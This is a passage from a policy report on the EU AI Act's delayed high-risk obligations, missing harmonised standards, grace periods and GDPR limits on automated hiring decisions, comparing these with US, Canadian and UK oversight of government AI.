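| August 2, 2028 | Duties start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
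| August 2, 2030 | Last date for older systems intended for public authorities |

Lawmakers attributed the delay to the standards, the alternative guidance and the national enforcement authorities all being behind schedule. Providers could legally comply with the Act without the standards, but lawmakers decided that enforcing the original date would cost providers too much and could lead to different interpretations in different countries.

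The Commission first proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with final dates that would apply even if they were not. This would have worked like the sunrise clause that Sofia Ranchordás describes. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which give vendors and public authorities more certainty but do not ensure that the standards will be ready.

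EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management, is the only harmonised standard available so far. The Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal on October 19, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard covers how a vendor organizes its work and doesn't specify how accurate its product must be. The other standards are still in development.

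Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only gained time by delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Her main complaint is that the requirements are too demanding, and a later start date does not change them. People who want stronger protection can also object to the delay, because a job applicant in 2027 will have fewer rights than she would have had under the original law, although lawmakers described the amendment as simplifying the rules without reducing protection.

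On November 27, 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). These standards will largely determine what the law means in practice, although no legislature votes on them.

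#### Systems already on the market

The postponement also extends the grace period for older AI to systems launched between August 2026 and December 2027. A high-risk system that is on the market before the duties start does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030 in any case, a deadline that was already in the original Act.

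The grace period depends on when the provider sold or put into service the first unit of a model. If a vendor first sells its hiring software in November 2027, a city that buys the same version in 2029 could use it until August 2030 before the high-risk rules apply. A competitor's product launched in January 2028 would have to comply at once. The vendor of the older product also has a reason to avoid major updates, or to describe them as minor, even if they would make the software more accurate.

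#### What binds public authorities now

Some parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025, it has banned practices such as social scoring, predicting solely from a profile that someone will commit a crime, and most emotion recognition at work and in schools. Since December 2, 2026, it has also banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Public authorities must also support AI training for their staff, but under the amendment they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

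For hiring software, data protection law is more important. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A city that rejects 1,900 applicants because of their scores, without reading their applications, would probably need a specific legal basis and safeguards such as human review. The regulation also requires an impact assessment for processing likely to be risky, but it does not set a maximum error rate for the software.

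### How the approaches compare

| | United States | Canada | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the use? | The agency | The department, using a scored questionnaire | The department decides only whether the tool needs a record | The provider, from a list in the law |
| Must anything stop? | High-impact AI without the minimum practices, unless waived or in a pilot | A new system must not start without an assessment | Nothing under the ATRS | Banned practices now; risky systems from December 2027 |
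| Who checks? | The agency; OMB may ask for evidence | The department, with expert review from Level II | The department | Mostly the provider, under national authorities |
| Do missing standards delay the duty? | No | No | No | Yes, by 16 months for the listed areas |

Canada and the EU leave less room to avoid the rules through classification. A Canadian department could escape the stricter safeguards for its hiring software only by changing its answers to the questionnaire, and a European vendor could not use the exemption at all. But a weakness of the EU's approach is that the provider decides the classification, although the buyer may know better how much recruiters rely on the scores.

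The US has the most explicit duty to switch off a running system that lacks safeguards, but agencies enforce it on themselves. In the EU and the UK, data protection regulators, which are independent of the agency that wants to keep the system, can order a public body to stop using personal data unlawfully. However, they do not check every AI system, and they can act only when data protection law has been breached.

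Canada has the strongest independent check before launch. At Level II and above, an expert must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary. The expert can work for another part of government or be a paid contractor, so the review is not fully independent. The public can still see more of it than under M-25-21, which allows a reviewer's comments to stay inside the agency. In the EU, providers will assess most listed systems themselves, with outside assessors involved mainly in biometrics. An applicant ranked by hiring software will often depend on the vendor's own tests, much as in the United States.

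Missing standards delayed only the EU's rules, partly because those rules carry heavier penalties. A company that breaks the high-risk requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, so it wants to know in advance which tests it has to pass. The three other governments could start sooner because their rules mainly require public bodies to follow a procedure or publish information, which they can do without defined tests. Only one harmonised standard had been published by October 2026, so EU lawmakers may again have to choose in 2027 between enforcing the requirements without the supporting tests and delaying them further.
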